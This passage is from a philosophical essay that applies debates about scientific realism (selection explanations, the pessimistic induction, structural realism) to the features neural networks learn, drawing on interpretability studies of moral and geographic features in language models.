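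A supposed moral feature might also register good and bad in general. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked a Qwen model whether it supported 175 statements on matters of value, such as whether abortion should be legal, and found the direction along which its hidden states varied most. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.964 with positions along a separate direction for pleasant and unpleasant words. For simple statements about alphabetical order, positions along it correlated at 0.995 with a direction that separated true from false. The team found a comparable direction in all eight models they examined. A researcher who found it using moral statements might well take it for a moral feature that networks converge on. But the model was about to give a verdict in each task, so the direction may represent little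 more than whether the answer would be yes or no.

Liga and colleagues wrote 58 pairs of phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question. Without the word "morally" in the prompt, the attention heads that move moral verdicts contributed the same share to these pairs as to judgments of conduct. With the word included, their share was about halfway between the shares for judgments of conduct and for descriptions of things. Disabling ten of these heads removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct on 400 scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads. The heads are important to the models, but they do not seem to distinguish wrongdoing from misfortune.

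The same researchers' test of the cue word "morally" is the clearest case of a moral feature failing when conditions change. In the small Llama model, 91 sparse-autoencoder features separated moral prompts from neutral ones. Their average activation was 0.150 on the moral prompts, which ended in "morally", and 0.001 on the neutral ones. When the researchers swapped the last words of the two sets, activation rose to 0.096 on the neutral prompts and fell to 0.007 on the moral ones. Like the network that classified stars by position, these features had passed a test in which the property of interest and the shortcut always occurred together.

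Some results are less discouraging. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medicine, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In people's ratings, morality and grammar were unrelated. One Qwen model's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's and at only 0.05 with grammar. Its grammar ratings were less accurate, and correlated at 0.43 with how moral people found the act. For example, it rated the grammar of a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. The effect remained when the researchers matched the versions for predictability, so it was not simply a response to unusual sentences.

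So this model used morality as a shortcut for judging grammar, and disabling the moral direction fixed the error. Cho and colleagues found the same confusion in several other open models but not in the closed ones they tested. In many models, including some closed ones, morality also affected ratings of economic value. That result is harder to interpret because the right answer was the price of a background object, such as a nurse's watch, and a model might reasonably have rated the act instead.

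No study seems to isolate taboo words or a tone of disapproval in this way. The design of Cho and colleagues would suit both. Researchers could describe each act in polite and profane versions, or in approving, neutral and indignant ones, check that people rate the versions as equally cruel, and measure how much the feature's activation changes. Tone is harder to isolate, because an indignant account usually includes details that a neutral one omits, and those details may lead people to judge the act more cruel.

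## Whether selection already explains the success

A shortcut feature lasts through training because it predicts well, whatever it tracks. Van Fraassen made a similar point about scientific theories in 1980, using two explanations of why a mouse runs from a cat. In the first, which he took from St Augustine, the mouse runs because it correctly perceives that the cat is its enemy. The Darwinian explanation does not require the mouse to perceive this, because species that could not cope with their enemies have died out. Van Fraassen argued that scientists likewise abandon theories that predict badly, and the survivors are "the ones which in fact latched on to actual regularities in nature". Their success is then no miracle, even if their claims about unobservable things are false.

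### What selection explains

Jarrett Leplin replied in 1997 that the qualifying rounds explain why the Wimbledon finalists are great players, because they eliminate weaker ones, but don't explain why a particular finalist is great, which depends on things like technique and fitness. Peter Lipton imagined a club that admits only people with red hair. The rule explains why every member has red hair, but to explain why one of them does, we would look at that person's genes. Park, in *On the Evolutionary Defense of Scientific Antirealism*, adds that a theory makes true predictions first and survives because of them, so its survival cannot explain why they are true.

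K. Brad Wray has developed van Fraassen's idea furthest. According to *Grounding the Selectionist Explanation for the Success of Science* (van der Merwe, 2023), Wray accepts the narrower question of why we have successful theories at all, which he thinks selection explains, and does not look for something those theories have in common. To succeed, a theory need only do better than its existing rivals by standards that scientists set. Medieval astronomers, for example, were generally content to place a planet in the right sign of the zodiac. Lipton also objected that past survival gives no reason to expect future success. Wray answers that nobody is surprised when a species that has survived until now continues to survive, unless its environment changes or a new competitor arrives. But this answer sets aside theories that succeed in new conditions, which are the ones that impress realists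 most.

Van der Merwe objects to the point about standards, arguing that if scientists' interests decided which theories counted as successful, science would be as prone to fashion as art. In this view, science's methods of selection are more stable because scientists insist on testing theories against the physical world. This objection helps van Fraassen more than it helps realists, because a theory can pass such tests if it is right about what people can observe, even if it is wrong about what they can't.

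Kyle Stanford proposed in 2000 that a theory succeeds because its predictions are close to those of the true theory, whatever that may be. Musgrave answers that this merely restates the success. Ptolemy's system correctly predicts when the outer planets will seem to move backwards because it gives each of them an epicycle lasting one year, which is the time the earth takes to go round the sun. Saying only that some true theory agrees with Ptolemy leaves out this detail, which explains the success.

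Kok Yong Lee argues that the realist and selectionist explanations are complementary. Elephants have long noses both because of their genes and because short-nosed elephants died out, and a theory could likewise succeed both because it is true and because scientists discarded its rivals. *The Realist and Selectionist Explanations for the Success of Science* objects that only someone who already accepts both explanations can call them complementary. Nobody thinks, for example, that the anger of Zeus complements colliding air masses as an explanation of lightning. Still, Lee's example shows that selection leaves room for a further explanation. Trained networks are easier to study in this respect, because researchers can examine their internals for the counterpart of the genes.

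### Selection and gradient descent

Van Fraassen's account would fit a network found by trial and error. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found networks this way, by generating them with random parameters and keeping those that made no mistakes on the training examples. The method works only for tiny tasks, because a random function has a probability of 1/2ⁿ of answering *n* yes-or-no questions correctly. Thirty questions would take about a billion attempts on average.

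Developers normally adjust a single network by *gradient descent*. If θ stands for the network's parameters and *L*(θ) for its error on the training examples, each step replaces θ with

θ − η∇*L*(θ)

where ∇*L* is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. Developers also discard whole models that turn out badly, but most of the improvement happens within one model, with no rivals to eliminate.

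Success on the training examples is therefore built in. Musgrave illustrates this with a scientist who measures *P* = 3 when *Q* = 0 and *P* = 10 when *Q* = 1, assumes the relationship is linear, and obtains *P* = 7*Q* + 3. The formula fits both measurements because she used them to construct it. However, *P* = 7*Q* + 3 + *cQ*(*Q* − 1) also fits both, for any value of *c*. At *Q* = 2, the line predicts 17 and the curve with *c* = 5 predicts 27, and the two measurements give no reason to prefer either prediction.

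Networks have the same freedom on a much larger scale. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard collection of pictures with random ones. The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly but failed on new pictures. Networks of the same design, trained on the true labels, did well on both the training pictures and new ones. Both groups fit their training labels, so that fit cannot explain why only the second group succeeded on new pictures.

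Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared the two ways of finding a network. Using a sampling method from physics, they estimated how well a typical network that fits all its training examples would classify new images, if someone had picked it at random from all such networks. For handwritten digits and their smallest network, the results were:

| Training images | Typical random network that fits them | Gradient descent |
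|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent. Gradient descent does better, but its advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) cites studies in which gradient descent behaved much like a random draw from the networks that fit. Gradient descent may therefore be closer to van Fraassen's selection than its mechanics suggest, though Pakman and colleagues used small networks whose parameters could only be 1 or −1. This still doesn't explain why a network that fits 600 images should get most of the others right.

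### Success on new inputs

Part of the answer is that researchers usually draw the test data from the same source as the training data. Suppose someone lists *M* candidate models in advance and tries them all on *n* random examples. A standard result in the theory of learning is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's error rate on new data from that source is within

ε = √(ln(2*M*/δ) / 2*n*)

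of its error rate on the examples. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.023. A candidate that made no mistakes on the examples will then almost certainly be wrong about at most 2.3 per cent of new cases, whether or not it is true. This supplies what Lipton found missing in van Fraassen's explanation, a reason to expect continued success, provided the new cases resemble the old ones.

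The guarantee is useful only when the list of candidates is short. Pakman and colleagues' smallest network has 75,958 parameters with two possible values each, so *M* is 2 to the power of 75,958. With 600 examples, ε is about 6.6, and a bound that large is useless because two error rates cannot differ by more than 1. With so many candidates, a good fit to the examples is weak evidence that a network will do well on new data.

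Many researchers therefore propose that, among all the networks that fit the data, training favours simple ones, just as most people would choose *c* = 0 in Musgrave's example. For some linear models, gradient descent provably finds the solution with the smallest parameters. But this doesn't explain why simple solutions should be the right ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the classical theorems concern simple *classes* of models, which are too inflexible to fit arbitrary data. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model, which also depends on how one describes the model. The family of curves sin(α*x*) has one adjustable number, yet it can divide any number of suitably placed points into two groups in every possible way.

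Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the name "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar principle. One could defend the assumption by saying that the world is simple, but they doubt that so general a claim explains much. The data may also contain simple patterns because of how people collect and sort it. This is plausible for labelled photographs, but less so for text that companies copy from the web more or less as they find it. Zhang and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a preference for simplicity is not enough on its own. Training presumably had the same preference when the labels were random, but the preference could not help because there was no pattern to find.

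The pattern may exist because of something in the world, which a successful feature may then track. A town's position is a compact way to predict what writers will say about its neighbours, climate and time zone, so a preference for compact solutions could lead a network to represent longitude. In that case, simplicity and tracking are parts of the same explanation. Tracking can also explain why a feature still succeeds after conditions change, which the resemblance between training and test data cannot explain. The network that told stars from moons by position was selected on pictures with the usual layout. That selection fully explains its success on more pictures of that kind, but it could not have explained success on pictures with the shapes moved.

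### One rule or many

A network can also track something real through several separate parts, without any single feature for it. Freeborn, in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, argues that this is the usual outcome. Large networks can fit data in many ways, most of them patchworks in which different parts handle different inputs. Training tends to reach a patchwork first because it improves the network by small local changes. Once the patchwork predicts well enough, training does little to replace it with one general rule.

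Freeborn's main example is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 5 = 3. Researchers trained a small network on some of the possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon answered the training sums almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the others. After much more training, its accuracy on the others rose suddenly to nearly perfect. The network had learned to represent numbers roughly as rotations. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 is a turn of 300 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150 degrees. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, and 90 degrees is 3. The change depended on *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters. Without it, the network continued to rely on memorised sums.

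The memorising network and the one with the general rule did equally well on the training sums, so selection for success on those sums could not have distinguished between them. By contrast, Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that the large language models they studied did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", such as neurons that respond when a number falls within a certain range. Newer models may work differently. Freeborn claims only a tendency, and he accepts that well-organised pieces can track real structure.

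His thesis seems to conflict with the idea that training favours simplicity, but the two may involve different standards of simplicity. A network with small parameters need not contain a single rule, although in the clock example a penalty on large parameters eventually produced one.

Patchworks also complicate the search for features. Suppose a network has one detector for cruelty to animals, another for bullying and a third for torture. A linear probe can add the three together, and the resulting direction will look like a single feature for cruelty. To check, researchers could train the probe only on bullying and cruelty to animals, then test it on torture. If it failed, the probe would have made separate detectors look like one feature.

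### A network without a history

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel hold that selection cannot be the explanation they are looking for, because AlphaFold 2 would predict proteins just as well if it had come into existence fully formed. They are right about the performance. An exact copy of a network's parameters works as well as the original, although nobody trained the copy separately, so how a network was made cannot be part of how it works.

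Selection does affect whether the success is surprising. If a network assembled by accident predicted thousands of protein shapes, the claim that it represented proteins accurately would explain its performance but not the coincidence that it existed. When a network is trained to make such predictions, its existence is no longer a coincidence. Training is therefore relevant to the no-miracles argument, which depends on what would be improbable.

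The thought experiment also does not show which mechanism produces the success. The network that sorted stars and moons by position would have done equally well without a training history, but its success would still not have been evidence that it represented their shapes.

### What training selects in a cruelty feature

Training on raw text rewards a language model for predicting what people write. This would explain why models have some way to anticipate condemnation, and why it keeps working on new text by similar writers, even if the feature does not track cruelty.

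Selection would not explain how a supposed cruelty feature predicts well. The feature might respond to an indignant tone, combine separate cues for animals, bullying and torture, or represent the deliberate infliction of suffering. Any of these could predict well enough to survive selection. The feature might even be a by-product. Red hair probably became common in some northern populations because the fair skin that goes with it makes vitamin D more efficiently in weak sunlight. The cruelty feature could similarly exist because of something else that the same parameters do.

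Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, separates whether a language model understands language from whether this gives it an understanding of the world. In the case of cruelty, knowing when writers use the word is different from knowing what happens to the victims. But writers also describe the victims' suffering, and a model that represented it would predict those passages better, so training puts some pressure on the model to track suffering as well as disapproval. Training puts no comparable pressure on it to be right about whether cruelty is wrong, except where that helps to predict what people write.

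## Whether today's learned concepts will be replaced

A feature that training selected because it predicts well may still be missing from the next model. Scientists have often replaced theories that predicted well, and the pessimistic induction is the argument that a theory's present success is therefore not good evidence that it is true.

### The ether and caloric

Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) lists a dozen past theories that worked well but whose central terms, by present standards, refer to nothing. He guessed that for every highly successful past theory that still seems to describe real things, half a dozen do not.

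Larry Laudan's strongest example against the no-miracles argument is the ether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled all of space and carried light as air carries sound. Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory implied that the shadow of a small round disc would have a bright spot at its centre. Waves passing the disc's edge all travel the same distance to that point, so they arrive in step and reinforce one another. An experiment confirmed this surprising prediction. James Clerk Maxwell said the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Physicists now think light needs no medium.

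Caloric was a fluid that supposedly flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. The theory explained how heat spreads and what it does in chemical reactions, and it helped Pierre-Simon Laplace correct Newton's formula for the speed of sound in air. Newton's formula was √(*P*/ρ), where *P* is the air's pressure and ρ its density. At room temperature this gives about 290 metres per second, but sound travels at about 343. Laplace, who believed in caloric, reasoned that a sound wave squeezes the air too quickly for the released heat to escape. The trapped heat makes the air springier, and the speed becomes √(γ*P*/ρ). For air γ is about 1.4, which gives the right answer, although caloric does not exist.

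Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, explains what Laudan's cases prove if they survive objections. If success were a reliable sign of truth, most current theories would be true, and the past theories that contradict them would be false. But many of those past theories were also successful, so success is not a reliable sign of truth. This conclusion removes a reason for believing current theories, but it does not predict that scientists will replace any particular one.

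### Replies on behalf of realism

Stathis Psillos answers that success supports only the parts of a theory that produced it. The bright spot follows from the assumption that light consists of waves that add together when they are in step, whatever the waves travel in. Laplace needed to assume that the heat stays in the squeezed air, but not that heat is a fluid. Later physicists kept both of the assumptions that were needed. Laudan had anticipated this reply and objected that realists usually want evidence to support a theory's deepest claims, which may not have contributed to its success.

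Kyle Stanford instead objects that realists use present science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts were responsible for its success, so the two lists naturally agree. Psillos replies that scientists can often identify the parts responsible for a theory's success without hindsight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* gives his example of Mercury, whose orbit slowly rotates. Einstein accepted that Newton's law of attraction correctly explained 531 arc-seconds of this rotation per century, and he required his own theory to recover the law as a limiting case.

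Stanford also offers his own induction, about scientists instead of theories. Scientists repeatedly accepted a theory without thinking of the one that later replaced it, even though the later theory fitted their evidence at least as well. He concludes that today's scientists are probably overlooking such alternatives too. Psillos, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, answers that this threatens realism only if the overlooked theories differ radically from the present ones. Realists can welcome them if they would keep most of the parts responsible for the present theories' success.

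Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, applies the point about base rates to Laudan's list, which may show only that true theories were once rare. Suppose true theories always succeed and 5 per cent of false ones do. If one theory in a group of 121 is true, it will succeed, and so will six of the 120 false ones. This matches Laudan's ratio of six successful false theories to one successful true theory, even though false theories seldom succeed. Saatsi objects, much as Magnus and Callender had, that nobody can count the discarded theories. Lewis's reply also supports current theories only if true ones have become much more common.

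*How the Growth of Science Ended Theory Change* (Fahrbach 2009) gives a reason to think that successful theories have stopped being replaced. At least 80 per cent of all scientific work dates from after 1950, and practically all of the most successful theories have been stable since then. Fahrbach's examples, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, include the atomic theory of matter, evolution and the role of germs in disease. Laudan's examples of successful theories that were later abandoned come from the small early part of the record. K. Brad Wray answers that a scientist in 1950 could have said the same about the years since 1890, and would have been wrong. Psillos thinks Wray's reply treats all periods as equally far from the truth, which would make general relativity as likely to be abandoned as Aristotle's crystalline spheres.

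### What would count as replacing a feature

The argument applies to machine learning if we replace theories with features. If each generation of models performs well with features that the next generation lacks, good performance is weak evidence that today's features correspond to anything real. The next generation might be a later stage of one model's training, a larger model of the same family, or a newly trained successor.

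The analogy is imperfect, because physicists had reasons for giving up the ether. A new network usually starts from random parameters, and no step of its training compares the old features with the evidence and rejects them. A feature's absence may be due to chance, so it counts for less than the refutation of a theory. Much also depends on the kind of change. These examples are invented:

| Change | Example | Could the old feature have tracked something real? |
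|---|---|---|
| Vanishes | Nothing in the new model separates cruel acts from others, yet it predicts text better | Doubtful |
| Splits | Separate features for bullying, torture and cruelty to animals | Yes, a broad class |
| Merges | One feature for every kind of harm | Yes, part of a wider class |
| Changes neighbours | The feature moves from beside "neglect" to beside "vulgar language" | Perhaps, but its name is in doubt |

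A concept that splits into several in a newer model is the least worrying case. Mineralogists found that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, but the jewellers who had used the name were still picking out real stones. A concept that vanishes is the most serious case and the hardest to establish, because the new model may represent the same property in another form. Researchers should therefore check whether a probe can still detect the property.

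### Changes in the tool

Researchers usually list a model's features with a sparse autoencoder, and two lists can differ because the autoencoders differ. The cleanest test keeps the model fixed. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M. Each learned 32,768 features from the same data in the same order, but they started from different random values. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features of one autoencoder with those of the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the two directions for detecting the feature had a cosine of at least 0.7 and the two directions for rebuilding the hidden state did too.

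Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these had a clear meaning, such as one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Anyone who treated each list as an inventory of the model's concepts would have concluded that many concepts had been replaced, although the model had not changed.

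Comparisons between models need these figures as a baseline. Suppose a study finds that an old model and a new one share 30 per cent of their features, and the same method finds that two autoencoders trained on the old model share 42 per cent. The share of features that survived is then closer to 0.30/0.42, or 71 per cent. This assumes that the features an autoencoder finds reliably are no more durable than the rest, which may be false.

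Some features are also much less stable than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75 per cent, which is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but they used a smaller dictionary and a looser test of similarity. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing some of the recurring features damaged the reconstruction of hidden states, and the model's predictions, far more than removing four times as many of the unstable ones. The unstable features responded mostly to surface details. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9 per cent of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11.3 per cent for the stable ones.

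This is close to Psillos's division between working and idle parts, and it escapes Stanford's objection because the researchers measured how often a feature recurred separately from how much it contributed. Even the unstable features were not pure noise, since those from different runs filled much the same region of the space of hidden states. The features from two runs were like two maps of one town whose axes point in different directions, so that each house has different coordinates.

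The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared autoencoders of eight sizes trained on one layer of GPT-2. The 1,536-feature autoencoder had 657 features with no close counterpart in the 768-feature one, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other features in the larger autoencoders were compounds, which the team split by training another autoencoder on the features' directions. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, fame, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

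Compound features arise because autoencoders are trained to use few features at a time. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but a large dictionary can hold nine, one for each combination, and then describe a blue square with one feature instead of two. Similarly, a large dictionary might contain "cruelty to animals" where a small one has "cruelty" and "animals". Neither list is the correct one, and Leask and colleagues are unsure whether correct units exist. They advise researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

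Autoencoders that perform about equally well can learn different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed hidden states nearly as well, but only 2 per cent of its features strictly matched those of the full version. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Stanford has to infer from history that successful theories have unknown rivals, whereas researchers can produce rival sets of features by changing the random seed or the amount of data.

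The longitude feature is not affected in the same way, because it was found with a linear probe. Paulo and Belrose trace the differences between runs to the autoencoder's error function, which has many separate low points where training can stop. A linear probe's error function, with its penalty on large weights, has exactly one, so repeating the calculation on the same examples gives the same direction. But the direction can change with the examples. Reblitz-Richardson's directions for the moral foundations changed almost completely when different sentences were used.

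### Changes in the model

A few studies follow features while a model trains. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, examined two Pythia models at seven points in training. They trained a new autoencoder at each point and matched features across points by whether they were active on the same tokens. New features appeared about 40 times more slowly after the first 1 per cent of training. Features present at that stage were much more likely to survive to the end if their activity was widely spread. In the smaller model, 43 per cent of the most widely spread quarter survived, compared with 0.6 per cent of the narrowest quarter. In the larger model, the figures were 38 and 0.4 per cent.

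High turnover of this kind does not mean that every feature is at risk. Saatsi discusses an example from Marc Lange, in which a company's board of ten has changed 240 times in ten years. All 240 changes could have been to one seat, while the other nine members served throughout. Stecher and colleagues similarly found a core of about 50 features in each model that persisted through most of training. Disabling the core in the larger model raised the error in predicting text by 0.52 nats (a unit based on the logarithm of the probability). Disabling the same number of similarly broad features that had not lasted raised it by 0.14. In the smaller model, the increases were 0.90 and 0.57, with overlapping margins of error.

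However, a feature can persist without tracking anything real. The core features that had the largest effect when disabled dealt with how text divides into bytes, and roughly a third of the core was already weakly active before training, when the parameters were random. These features may last because of the network's design. The number of features that disappeared is also uncertain, since using a new autoencoder at each point in training would lose some features even if the model did not change.

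*Crosscoders* reduce this problem by learning a single dictionary for several stages of training. With this method, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that some features of Pythia first detected particular tokens and later detected abstract groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. A feature for the word "cruel" might likewise turn into a feature for cruelty. Whether that counts as one feature improving or one feature replacing another is partly a matter of definition, as is whether Dalton and modern chemists mean the same thing by "atom".

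There is less evidence about separate models. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) reports that Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters often have similar features, but it compares only that pair, and the two share a tokenizer, which makes matches easier to find. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) covers models of several families, sizes and release dates. It breaks each prediction down into the effects of combinations of input words. The few combinations that affected more than one model had strong effects, while the many that affected only one had weak effects that largely cancelled out. If later models lose mainly weak effects of this kind, Psillos's reply works well for networks.

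No study seems to have followed a named concept, such as cruelty, through several generations of a company's models, with a baseline for how much the tool's results vary on their own. The closest is *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026), which includes OLMo 1, 2 and 3. The layers that matter most for reciting memorised text were similar across these three models and less similar across unrelated families. But a layer can keep the same function while its features change, so this result doesn't show whether the models kept the same concepts.

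### Whether agreement grows with scale

Realists can also answer Laudan with William Newton-Smith's 1981 argument that, although every theory may eventually prove false, later theories predict better because they are nearer the truth. Huh and colleagues found that stronger networks are more alike, which suggests a similar optimistic induction, in which each generation's features come closer to something fixed.

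The longitude feature fits this well. Static word vectors already carried a rough signal of where places are, the Pythia models carried a better one, and Llama-2 carried the best of the three. Later models refined the older signal more than they discarded it, much as Einstein's theory kept Newton's law as an approximation. The general trend is less secure, because it depends on the measure of similarity, and Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models did not continue it on tests of reasoning. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, among instruction-tuned models, adding ones with 7 billion or more parameters did not raise the agreement about how emotions relate to one another. The closest match, a correlation of 0.919, was between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Meta made the smaller model partly by pruning and distilling Llama 3.1 models, so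 the match is better evidence of shared ancestry than of an effect of scale.

A version of Wray's answer to Fahrbach also applies to learned concepts. Image classifiers of the late 2010s agreed with one another in many ways, including on the patterns invisible to people that Ilyas and colleagues described. An observer at the time could have taken that agreement as a sign that the features would last. But Li and colleagues later found that these patterns were much less useful to networks trained by other methods.

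A feature's survival from one generation of models to the next is also weaker evidence than its disappearance. Successive models learn from much of the same text, and newer ones learn partly from text that older ones wrote, so features that reflect only writing habits can survive too. Suppose that a feature which tracks a real property has a 90 per cent chance of surviving into the next generation, and one that reflects a writing habit has a 70 per cent chance. Survival then multiplies the odds that the feature tracks a real property by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, while disappearance divides them by 0.3/0.1, or 3. Current evidence of persistence can therefore weaken the pessimistic induction about features without doing much to show that they are real.

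### Moral features and moral history

Unlike longitude, moral features can be replaced because a company prefers different behaviour. Yu and colleagues found that later training rewires some of the moral directions that a model learns from raw text, so a company can change how its next model represents fairness without any new evidence about fairness. Such a change would be little evidence of whether the old feature was accurate, just as a government ban on a theory would not refute it.

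Human moral concepts have changed as well. In the first century Seneca defined cruelty as harshness of mind in exacting punishment and classed killing for pleasure as savagery instead. The modern concept merges the two and covers more victims. Slaveholders long denied that ordinary floggings were cruel, and the British Parliament did not outlaw the cruel treatment of cattle until 1822. Psychologists' theories of morality keep changing too. Recent versions of Moral Foundations Theory split Fairness into Equality and Proportionality.

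These changes may not belong in Laudan's induction. His cases are theories that made successful predictions, and it is unclear what would count as comparable success for a moral concept. He also counts the ether as a failure by the standards of present physics, which even most of his opponents accept. A moral sceptic who calls Seneca's concept mistaken by present standards relies on standards the sceptic considers no more correct than Seneca's. The sceptic can avoid this problem with an argument like Saatsi's, granting the realist's assumption that widely accepted moral concepts are accurate and then deriving a contradiction from the record of disagreement.

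The realist can answer with the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. On this theory, a word refers to whatever caused the events that led people to introduce it, even if they described it badly. "Cruelty" might then have referred to the same thing all along, while people slowly learned how much it covers. But Psillos points out that, for scientific terms, this theory makes it too easy for a word to refer successfully. The events that lead people to introduce a word almost always have some cause, so "phlogiston" and "witch" might refer to something too.

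The supposed cruelty feature may track descriptions of one person deliberately hurting another and of the victim's pain, or it may track which of these acts writers call cruel. Such descriptions occur in texts from every period, so models trained on future writing will probably still need some way to represent them. Writers' judgments about which of these acts are cruel have changed repeatedly, and a feature that tracks those judgments will change with them.

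## Whether shared structure is what the argument supports

Features can split, merge or vanish from one generation of models to the next, while the models still treat many of the same inputs as similar to one another. A realist could therefore stop defending shared features and defend only shared structure, the pattern of relations among inputs. Philosophers of science have debated a similar retreat since 1989.

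### Equations that survived the ether

In that year John Worrall revived *structural realism*, the view that we should believe what successful theories say about relations, not about the nature of the things related. His main example was Fresnel, who had worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. Suppose a ray strikes the glass at an angle *i* from the perpendicular and continues inside it at an angle *r*. If the light vibrates parallel to the surface, the reflected vibration is weaker than the incoming one by the factor

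sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*)

If it vibrates at right angles to that direction, the factor is

tan(*i* − *r*) / tan(*i* + *r*)

For ordinary glass and a ray at 45 degrees, *r* is about 28 degrees and the factors are 0.30 and 0.09. Energy is proportional to the square of the vibration's amplitude, so the glass reflects about 9 per cent of the first kind of light and less than 1 per cent of the second.

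Fresnel thought these formulas described the movement of particles in a solid ether. Maxwell's later theory yields the same formulas, but in it they describe vibrations of an electromagnetic field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) quotes Worrall's conclusion that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content". Henri Poincaré had made a similar point early in the twentieth century. In a passage quoted in *Against All Likelihood* (2026), he wrote that a relation can outlast a theory although "the something which we then called motion, we now call electric current".

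Structural realism is meant to answer both the pessimistic induction and the charge that a false theory's success would be a miracle. It holds that old theories succeeded because they had the structure right, and that their successors kept it. Even some theories about things that do not exist fit this account. Chemists who believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston classed burning, breathing and the calcination of metals (heating them in air until they turn to powder) as one kind of process, and smelting ore as its reverse. Lavoisier's oxygen theory kept this classification.

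Worrall's version leaves room for things whose nature we cannot know. In 1998, James Ladyman argued for a stronger version, *ontic* structural realism, which takes relations to be basic. Its boldest form holds that only structure exists. Part of the motivation comes from quantum physics. Two electrons can be in a joint state in which neither has a definite spin in any direction, yet their spins are certain to be opposite. The relation therefore does not follow from what each electron is like. Critics such as Anjan Chakravartty reply that there cannot be relations without things that stand in them.

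### Relations among inputs

The evidence from neural networks seems to fit structural realism. Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same layer of one model can learn mostly different features. Yet separately trained models still match to some extent in which inputs they represent as similar. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude from networks' success that the networks' representations correspond to *entities* in the world. A structural realist would conclude only that the relations between those representations correspond to relations in the world.

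You and colleagues, who found that models agree less about distances than about which inputs are linked, measured how quickly the agreement falls as the test becomes stricter. They took the links on which a vision model and a language model agreed, either between neighbours or in the spanning trees, and gave each link a weight

*w* = exp(−|log *D*_A − log *D*_B| / τ)

*D*_A and *D*_B are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models, and τ sets how much disagreement the test tolerates. If one length is 10 per cent greater than the other, *w* is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost zero when τ is 0.01. Across 204 pairs of models, the neighbour score kept 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its unweighted value at these three settings, and the tree score kept nearly the same shares.

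A stricter test always gives a lower score, but the trend towards more agreement in larger models also weakened. It weakened again with a different definition of distance and in 143 pairs of video and text models. Models that converge on relations but not on distances are roughly what a structural realist would hope for. However, the neighbour overlap between pictures and captions is low, whereas Fresnel's formulas survived intact.

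Machine-learning researchers may not think of representations in this way. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) classified the philosophical assumptions of five papers on neural networks. Three treated structure as something that people or training procedures impose on data, and none treated it as something that networks discover in nature. But five papers is a very small sample, and Culcu classified them alone.

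### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that science reveals only the structure of the world behind our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this claim has almost no content. His reply relied on a fact about relations that a small example can show.

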